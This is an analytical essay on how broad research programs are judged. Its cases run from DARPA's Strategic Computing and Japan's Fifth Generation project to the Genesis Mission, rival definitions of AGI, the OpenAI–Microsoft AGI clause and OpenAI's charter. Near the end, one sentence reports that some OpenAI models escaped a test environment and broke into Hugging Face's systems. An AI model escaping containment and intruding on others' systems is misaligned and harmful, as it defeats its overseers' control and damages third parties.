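DARPA's mission is to prevent technological surprise for the United States and create it for the country's enemies, and no result would complete it. Eisenhower's administration set up the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its first three assignments were space, missile defence and detecting nuclear tests. NASA took over most of the space work that year, and the other two programs later moved elsewhere in the Defense Department.

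In 1965 the deputy secretary of defense, Cyrus Vance, favoured abolishing the agency. By the early 1970s its work on missile defence and nuclear test detection was largely finished. DARPA survived by finding new work, especially on non-nuclear ways to counter Soviet forces. Ergas saw the same habit of finding new work in successful French agencies. At DARPA it led to both stealth aircraft and Future Combat System.

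DARPA is therefore much closer to a capacity-building program than most of the programs it funds are. A few of those programs have also been broad, such as Strategic Computing, its 1980s machine intelligence program.

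## Programs that build capacity instead of pursuing one goal

A national scheme to train engineers is never complete, but every few years its sponsors have to decide whether to keep paying for it. Since there is no end result to judge, they usually look at how many people the program has trained, what tools it has built and what other experts think of its work. Renewed funding is also a rough measure, since a sponsor who could have stopped paying chose to continue.

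All these measures can mislead. A program can train thousands of engineers badly or build a tool that nobody uses. Expert reviewers may want their own field to get more money, and politicians may renew a program because it employs people in their districts. The measures are more informative when they depend on outsiders with something to lose, such as an employer who hires the trainees.

### Licklider's office

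In 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set up a computing research office at ARPA, as DARPA was called until 1972. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), he wanted to connect people and computers in ways that would increase human abilities. No single result could have shown that this goal had been fully achieved.

Licklider's office at ARPA funded people its managers trusted. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, describes how a manager would call a researcher about a possible project. If they agreed, the researcher sent a proposal that ARPA had already more or less approved. The office also gave "Centers of Excellence" grants to build up a few university computing departments while the field was very young.

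The office's best-known product was the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which it built after Licklider left. The engineering firm BBN won the contract and had equipment running on site nine months later. Alexander McKenzie, who worked on the network at BBN, thought the lack of paperwork had helped. The firm filed no monthly spending reports and could choose an adequate computer without inviting bids. McKenzie wanted the government to return to "accountability for the results, rather than accountability for the pennies".

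McKenzie's firm had benefited from this arrangement, so he was not a neutral witness. Researchers at departments without the grants complained that the office had unfairly overlooked them. The method also depended on managers who knew the field well and had good judgement, and a sponsor could not have told in 1962 whether Licklider was one. The best evidence came later, when people outside the office used what it had paid for.

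### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made its promises much more publicly. In 1982 it began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and work with human language. Roland and Shiman think the hope of automatic translation was a large part of the motive. The ministry spent roughly $400 million and divided the work into three stages, from basic components to a full prototype.

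The project produced working parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, and software for logical reasoning, but no machines that could converse or translate well. Japanese computer makers had lent engineers to the project but showed little interest in selling its machines, partly because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The main project ended that year, as planned, although a smaller follow-on continued for a while.

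Because the program had a fixed term, the ministry could stop without declaring failure. The program had produced prototypes but not the expected translators, so the ministry and its critics could both cite accurate evidence for their views.

The project had a large effect in the United States. Many members of Congress feared losing the lead in computing to Japan, and American researchers used that fear to get more government funding.

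### Strategic Computing changes its goal

DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost $1 billion on top of its normal spending on computer research. According to the abstract of DARPA's *Strategic computing*, the agency planned to create "a new generation of machine-intelligence technology" for critical defence problems. Roland and Shiman describe machines meant to run ten billion instructions per second and to see, hear, speak and think like a human.

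Two of the program's founders disagreed about how to reach its goal. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, pictured the work as a pyramid. Better tools for making chips would lead to better chips, then to faster computers and more capable software, with machine intelligence at the top. He wanted to follow whatever research went well. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, needed something to show Congress, so he named specific products. Kahn thought nobody could predict where the technology would go, so he considered naming products "something of a fool's errand", in the words of Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

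*Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists Cooper's products as a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle management software for the Navy. The October 1983 plan included both Kahn's pyramid and a timeline for Cooper's products, but it did not settle what would happen if the research went in a direction that didn't help the vehicle. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985.

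Their successors kept changing the plan, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Saul Amarel, who ran the computing office from 1985 to 1987, spent much of his time trying to recover money lost in budget cuts. His successor, Jack Schwartz, thought nobody could direct the development of a technology as complex as machine intelligence, and preferred to support whatever was already advancing quickly. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, showed little promise, so he withdrew support from them, even though the pilot's assistant and the other products depended on them.

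Stephen Squires, who later ran the office, concentrated on speed and wanted a computer that could perform a trillion operations per second. DARPA reused the pyramid diagram but began calling the work "high performance computing", and a set of "grand challenges" for fast computers replaced machine intelligence as the goal.

The program's managers changed its goal without anyone having to declare that they had missed the original one. An outsider who asked in 1992 whether the program was succeeding would have been told about fast computers. Schwartz may still have been right to stop funding expert systems, and a research manager who never changes course will waste a lot of money. Roland and Shiman also credit the program with some remarkable technical successes.

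### What the robotic vehicle did to the research

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was supposed to combine the program's research in a machine that could drive itself. DARPA chose Martin Marietta, a large defence company, as the main contractor, while university researchers worked on computer vision.

Martin Marietta pressed DARPA to set precise intermediate benchmarks. As Gilliam describes it, the company then found ways to meet them with as little new technology as possible. This made commercial sense, because an experimental component might have failed during a test, but the vehicle was supposed to put such components to use. Roland and Shiman called part of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

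The universities were partly to blame. Many vision researchers cared more about interesting algorithms than about making a vehicle work, and their algorithms often failed when engineers installed them in the vehicle. The demonstrations were useful because they exposed this problem, which might have stayed hidden in a laboratory.

DARPA had divided the work into phases and dropped Martin Marietta after the first. Carnegie Mellon University, whose robotics institute valued both new research and practical engineering, continued the work on self-driving vehicles. On the road, its NavLab III relied on a laptop that was not part of Strategic Computing, although the program had paid for new kinds of computers partly to run such vehicles.

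Still, Carnegie Mellon kept its skills after Strategic Computing ended. Eleven years later, in 2004, its vehicle travelled farthest in DARPA's first desert race. That fits the idea that the program built capacity, though other sponsors and much better computers also contributed.

### Who judged Strategic Computing

The program ended on 30 June 1993, and according to Roland and Shiman "only the accountants noticed". In May, Congress's auditors had criticised DARPA's high performance computing work for neglecting software. They also confirmed that the agency had made no major purchases of new machines from rivals of its two favoured suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. The auditors had examined how DARPA bought computers, not whether it had achieved machine intelligence. Squires lost his job in August.

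DARPA commissioned an independent history, but a new office director decided to cancel the contract because he thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. He briefly changed his mind, then withdrew the money again. Roland finished the book without it, and it came out nine years after the program ended. The historians never got full access to DARPA's records. They concluded that the program had developed some good components but failed to connect them into an intelligent machine. The program's veterans still disagreed about what its goals had been.

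### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy now runs a program with similarly broad ambitions. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Its core is a shared platform that gives researchers access to government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and sets these deadlines for the Secretary of Energy:

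| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Submit a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify computing resources the mission can use |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories that could run experiments directed by AI |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" of the platform on at least one challenge |
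| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president, and again every year |

The department published 26 challenges on 12 February. This fits the order's timetable, which gave the White House a month to review and expand the January list.

The August deadline is harder to judge. On 24 June the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle developed with AI. NNSA (2026) called this "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". On 22 July the department showed the platform itself at a summit in Washington. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the demonstration was a pre-recorded video that played after several delays and left some of the audience slightly disappointed.

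Either event might count, because the order does not define "initial operating capability" or name anyone to decide whether the department has achieved it. The secretary only had to "seek to" demonstrate that capability if money was available. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists what the program had gathered by its first anniversary: 297 research projects at 369 institutions, a new supercomputer called Lux, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources from partners. The list shows the program's capacity, but not yet how much science it has produced.

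The mission's overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The executive order contains no such target, but the department was using it by February 2026 (Zhang, 2026). The target has a number and a date, but it can't be checked yet because nobody has settled what to count. If the department counted scientific papers, researchers could double the total by having AI write them, without learning anything new.

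University researchers raised this problem at a Genesis summit. The Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) records a strong consensus that publications and citations are poor measures of productivity. Participants preferred to measure impact, such as new tools that industry adopts, but admitted that this is slow and hard to quantify. They said a discovery usually takes around 20 years to have an impact. If so, much of the impact of this decade's research will come after the deadline, unless AI also shortens the delay.

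Some of the individual challenges are more precise. One is to at least double the speed of delivering nuclear reactors and cut their operating costs by more than half, and another is to halve the time that planning and paperwork take at hazardous nuclear sites. Others, such as a project to unify physics "from quarks to the cosmos", have no obvious endpoint. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, objected that Genesis had 26 goals while the Manhattan Project had one. It urged the department to choose a handful and set numerical targets for them. The department has since increased the total to 33.

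Genesis is therefore a capacity-building program, even though it is called a mission and has been compared with the atomic bomb project. A few of its challenges could become missions if the department gave each one a baseline, a date and an outside judge.

Congress has the most power over what happens next. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, calls it a decade-long endeavour and says lack of money is limiting it. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Congress's control of funding is a check on the program, but Congress also considers the deficit and local interests, so a cut would not necessarily mean that the research had gone badly.

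### What sponsors can demand

Spending is the easiest thing to check. Roland and Shiman gave the cost of Strategic Computing to the cent, $1,000,417,775.68, even though the program's veterans could not agree on what it was for. In November 2026, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis. Auditors can check whether funds were diverted without deciding what scientific productivity means.

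Sponsors can also set rules for conduct, such as fair competition for contracts and honest reporting, although such rules can slow the work. In the mid-1980s, new laws required DARPA to advertise most contracts and limited what its managers could discuss with possible bidders. One manager, Paul Losleben, said he had twice his earlier budget but was accomplishing less. Another, Ronald Ohlander, thought the extra money more than made up for the paperwork. The earlier, informal style had helped managers move quickly, but it had also made it easier for them to favour friends.

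Interim products need more care, because Martin Marietta showed that a contractor can pass a test and still defeat the test's purpose. One remedy is to check whether people outside the program choose to use what it makes. For Genesis, that could mean checking whether scientists still use the platform when they have a good alternative, or whether Genesis tools help a company build a reactor faster.

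A capacity-building program has no promised end result, so nobody can hold its managers to delivering one. A sponsor can still set an end date, as Japan's ministry did, and require the managers to make a new case for any work after that.

### Does a frontier lab belong here?

A frontier lab looks much like a capacity-building program in its daily work. It hires researchers, buys computing power and releases a series of improved models, while customers and investors decide whether to keep paying. OpenAI and Anthropic are also partners in Genesis. OpenAI's newer aim of making advanced AI abundant fits this type too.

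But sales are a poor check on progress toward AGI. A customer who pays for programming help wants working code and has no reason to ask whether the lab is closer to its stated aim. With enough satisfied customers, the lab can continue for decades without reaching AGI or admitting that it can't. Genesis has to return to Congress for money and explain what it is trying to do, while a profitable lab could fund its research from its own income.

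The lab also tells investors, staff and the public that its work leads to a particular result, which Licklider never had to do, and it justifies the cost and the risk by the importance of that result. It is reasonable to judge a lab by its spending, conduct and products if it only wants to sell better software each year, but a lab that asks for support because it is building AGI also owes people a success criterion.

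Some of OpenAI's aims can be judged sooner. The company forecasts that it will automate its own research by March 2028. That could serve as an interim product with a date if OpenAI said how much of the research it expects to automate and who will check.

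## Whether "achieve AGI" works as a success criterion

The obvious success criterion for an AGI program is to achieve AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought his company had achieved it. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed, but several researchers did not. More test results would probably not have settled the disagreement, because people had different ideas of what AGI is.

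OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a group of 33 researchers around Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have each published a definition of AGI. The same four questions apply to each definition: what is measured, what result counts as AGI, who decides whether it has been achieved, and what happens if it has.

### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see some merit in this definition because it concerns what a system can do, not how it works inside, and because people can try to measure economic value.

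But the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most," and different measures can give different answers. In a town that pays its builders, nurses and cooks $60 million a year and its office workers $40 million, a model that beats every office worker but can do nothing else would cover 40% of the work by wages, so it would not be AGI. But the office work might include 300 kinds of task and all the other work only 200, in which case the model would cover 60% of the kinds of task and would count as AGI.

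OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues note that the company closed its robotics division in 2021, and they take this as a sign that it did not mean to include physical work. If jobs such as building, nursing and cooking are left out, a model that can do only office work easily meets the definition.

Another problem is whether a system has to be in use to count as AGI. A model might read X-rays better than a hospital's radiologists while the law forbids the hospital to rely on it. Morris and colleagues think a definition based on economic value implies that people must actually deploy the system. They would rather judge a system by what it could do, since laws and customs can delay its use for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

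Economic value also changes over time. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what societies choose to reward. AI itself can change it by lowering the price of office work, which would then make up a smaller share of the town's spending. A model that once covered more than half of that spending could fall below half without getting any worse.

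The charter doesn't say who decides whether a system qualifies, and it attaches no consequence to meeting the definition. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which is shorter but even harder to check. Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" are higher still. To earn a rating as a general system, a model must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks are not required.

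The paper compares a system only with people who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a model's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, but they place OpenAI's definition at "Exceptional", two levels higher. A system could therefore count as AGI to many researchers but fall well short of the definition in OpenAI's charter.

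In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. The September 2025 version still marks Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", but its ratings of particular models date from 2023, so they aren't much use for judging current ones.

A percentile is a clear result for any single task. But the paper doesn't list the tasks to test, and it acknowledges that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tests. Two honest examiners could choose different tasks and give the same system different ratings.

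Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide thinking into ten faculties:

- perception, attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, problem solving and executive functions such as planning
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text and movement
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
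- social cognition

Examiners would give a system private tasks that it could not have seen in training. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then calculate the percentage of these adults that the system beats in each faculty. An independent third party would audit the tasks and the results, which is a better answer to who decides than the charter or the levels give.

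The comparison group is different from the one in the 2023 paper, which matters because a model that drafts contracts better than 95% of adults might still be worse than half of all lawyers.

Burnell and colleagues have not scored any real models. They don't think existing tests are good enough, and they found large gaps in test coverage for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also set no pass mark. They write that a system that beat the median person in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and that one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, they would want more scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

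### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a pass mark for AGI, which it defines as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

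| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as repeating a grocery list given earlier. This is one test of long-term storage, a category in which neither model scored any points. In memory retrieval, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for quickly producing ideas and words, but none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts.

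In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, although OpenAI had released several newer ones, so anyone who wants a current score has to run the tests themselves.

The paper describes tasks that anyone can try on a model by hand, and testers may add the best evaluations available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date when a model masters one particular test. But two testers may use different questions and disagree about the answers, and no one has the authority to settle the disagreement.

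Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would still get nine points for speed, and he doubts that anything unable to retain new information can be generally intelligent. The objection is convincing for partial scores, since a model with 90 points might be slightly weak at everything, or it might be excellent at nine abilities and unable to store memories. The objection does not affect the pass mark, because no system can reach 100 without memory.

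The pass mark is also too strict. A model could be a better mathematician than anyone alive and still not count as AGI because it can't keep a beat, which is one of the auditory tasks. A well-educated deaf adult would fail too. The score is probably more useful for listing a model's weaknesses than for deciding whether a program has reached its goal.

The group also deliberately left out economic value and physical skills. A model could score 100 and still be unable to do most paid work, because so much of it requires specialist knowledge or a body.

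### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left others to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI, but added "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

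A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that contracts no longer depended on the term and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site, and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Astra was very capable. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 72.6% on a set of computer tasks that took it about 40 minutes each, according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). Whether this makes it AGI depends on the definition.

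| Definition | What Astra would need | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | To outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unsettled |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | To match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Plausibly yes, but there is no agreed list of tasks |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | No pass mark | None possible until the missing tests exist |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points out of 100 | Probably no, because one gap is enough to fail |

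OpenAI could have provided better evidence for its own definition. Its GDPval benchmark consists of tasks from real occupations, but the company reported no GDPval result for Astra, as the news site EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. A high score would not have been proof, since GDPval covers only some kinds of work, but it would have been more relevant than a mathematics test.

Brockman instead drew attention to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar game-like environments. The result depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and lets it act. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score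 came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI highlighted the higher figure in its announcement.

Neither number is wrong. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, tools included, because that is what people use. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But a lab that had promised to stop, or to declare success, at 90% on ARC-AGI-3 could have used these two scores to argue that it had or had not reached the threshold, unless its promise specified the harness.

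The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the 33 researchers behind the Hendrycks group's definition of AGI, was impressed by the model but did not think that success on the benchmark proved it was AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) predicts many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Johnson thought the public evidence could not show that Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it against.

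Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so he has an interest in the claim, though that doesn't make him wrong.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), published a few months earlier, found a similar split. It used several families of definitions and evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's levels, the psychological tests used by Hendrycks's group, and measures of how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was unclear under economic definitions because there wasn't enough evidence on how far AI could replace workers. One author did all the scoring, so other people might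 score the claim differently under some definitions.

OpenAI also decided that Astra had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, a label with much clearer consequences. As Fried explains, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In response, OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, and it could do so without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

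Sam Altman has been moving away from the term "AGI" since at least 2024, when he said he no longer thought of it as "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. In August 2025 he called it "not a super useful term". Around the time of Astra's release, he said on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". These criticisms are reasonable, but they are awkward for Altman to make because his company's mission statement depends on the term.

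### The contract that depended on AGI

Until April 2026, a lot of money could have depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the relevant terms through the companies' announcements and press reports. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

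This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The only public definition was in the charter, and the two companies could have argued for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work."

OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed on a more definite test in 2023, according to a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

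A figure like that is much easier to check than the charter, but it measures commercial success, not intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular assistant that was no better than an average office worker, or miss the target because it gave away a machine that outperformed every scientist. The figure was also less firm than it looked, because the agreement referred to systems *able* to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to judge a forecast.

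The companies added an outside judge in October 2025. Under the terms announced by OpenAI (2025) in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The consequences were specific:

- The agreement to share revenue would last until the panel verified AGI, although the payments would be spread over a longer period.
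- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.

Some of Microsoft's rights no longer depended on AGI. It could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

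On paper, this was the most complete AGI criterion anyone had agreed to. It had a definition, a judge and consequences, and the party that would gain from a declaration could not confirm it alone. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticizes the companies for not publishing the definition, the panel's criteria or the names of its members. It also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said earlier in 2025 that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

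On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032 but lose exclusivity, and would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's answer in September supports that reading.

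OpenAI never publicly declared AGI while the clause was in force, so nobody outside the companies learned how the panel would have worked. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, about four months after the clause ended, so his claim did not change what either company owed the other. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent Astra to the panel, and a positive finding would have ended the revenue sharing and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods.

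The clause shows that two companies can define AGI precisely enough for a contract when they have a strong reason to. It is weak evidence that they can define it well, since the only public version of the test was about profits. The contract also dealt only with rights and payments, and never required anyone to stop building more capable systems.

### The promise to stop and assist

The charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it could have had more drastic consequences. The promise applied only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

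The charter does not say who would estimate those odds. Success here means building AGI, so the estimate depends on how AGI is defined. A forecaster might give a rival a 70% chance of reaching Competent AGI within two years and a 20% chance of outperforming people at most paid work. OpenAI would have to help the rival under the first definition but not under the second. "Value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" are open to argument too, and a company has little incentive to apply either term to a competitor.

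The consequence is clearer, but its details are unspecified. OpenAI could stop competing by ending its largest training runs or by closing its whole business. It could assist by lending a few safety researchers or by handing over most of its computing power.

Brockman's claim makes the promise harder to interpret. Anthropic, Google and Meta all released updated models in the same week as Astra. If AGI arrived at about that time, one or more of these rivals may well have had a better-than-even chance of reaching it during the previous two years. OpenAI would have needed to decide whether any of them was safety-conscious enough to help. It could have said that no rival would get there first, and the charter did not require it to publish its reasoning. A lab that always believes it is ahead will never have to act on a promise like this. If OpenAI has built AGI, the promise no longer applies,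 because nobody else can build it first.

OpenAI's promise to step aside for another project may already have lapsed. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the charter with the principles Altman published on 26 April 2026 and found no mention of stepping aside in the new text. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June with the promise intact, so a reader of both pages could not tell whether the company still considered itself bound.

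In the April principles, Altman says that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he doesn't explain there why the old promise is missing. He does write that the company has far more influence than it had a few years earlier. He expects periods of joint safety work that would involve more parties than the old promise did, but they don't commit OpenAI to stop competing.

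A post on Altman's personal blog that month suggests one reason for the change. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. If AGI is shared widely, it matters less which lab builds it first, and the other labs have less reason to stand aside. But the original promise was a response to the danger of a race, and sharing the results does not slow the race.

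### Whether AGI should be the goal at all

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim rather than just define it better. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and they think talk of AGI makes each one worse. Several of these traps directly affect success criteria.

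People who use the same word can believe they agree when they don't. An investor thinking of customer service and a scientist thinking of human memory can both support a plan to build AGI, and they may not discover that they mean different things until someone says the work is finished. Vague goals also lead to bad science, because nobody can refute an unclear claim. For example, no possible test result would have forced Brockman to withdraw his statement about Astra.

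Definitions of AGI also contain value judgements. Someone who defines AGI by paid work has decided that unpaid care counts for less, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when people present such choices as purely technical. They also warn that money, prestige or luck can push a field toward goals with little merit, such as top benchmark scores. They were skeptical of the ARC tests for this reason more than a year before OpenAI advertised its 99.9% score.

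The paper recommends specific goals, many of them at once, and a wider range of people to choose them. Specific goals fit well with checkable criteria. For instance, a lab could aim to halve the time needed to test a new antibiotic, and a hospital could later confirm whether it had succeeded. But the paper also suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a replacement for AGI if the field still wants one unifying goal. Most people would approve of that goal, but it is even harder to check than AGI.

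The paper is written as a reply to the view that AGI should remain the field's main goal. Much of the argument for that view comes from Morris and colleagues, who point out that the goal of human-level intelligence has guided AI research since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and that a shared definition would help people compare models, assess risks and write policy. Burnell and colleagues add that a system with all human cognitive abilities would have many uses, from personal tutoring to scientific research. A single general model can now write software, solve mathematics problems and fill in tax forms, and a field that had pursued only narrow goals might have been slower to build one.

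Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can reply that if everyone pursues one goal, the field may miss a better approach. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades while much of the AI industry invested in expert systems.

Both sides could be partly right, because a goal can be good for choosing a direction but bad for deciding when to stop. Sailors steered by the North Star without expecting to arrive there. The goal of AGI may have helped researchers choose general methods over narrow ones, even if nobody could ever say they had finished.

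The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of a finishing line for AGI, arguing in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that no single threshold of capability will bring sudden changes to the economy or society. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which either explodes or doesn't. A technology's economic effects depend on how quickly businesses and governments adopt it and reorganise their work around it, which can take decades.

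OpenAI similarly described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness" in a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder. Brockman also spoke of looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI had arrived. A milestone identified in hindsight is useful for writing history, but developers can't use it to decide whether to begin the next training run.

Morris and colleagues would reply that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, which examiners can test before anyone adopts it. That is a fair answer for capability, but OpenAI's stated mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and a laboratory test can't show that people have benefited.

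The argument about slow adoption is also less reassuring about danger. A business may need years to reorganise around a new model, but an attacker can use it immediately. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened without anyone having to adopt the models, and before OpenAI had released Astra or said anything about an AGI era.

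## Who can hold a frontier lab to its stated mission

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but humanity as a whole can't call the company to account, so a smaller body has to. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens calls such a body a forum. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

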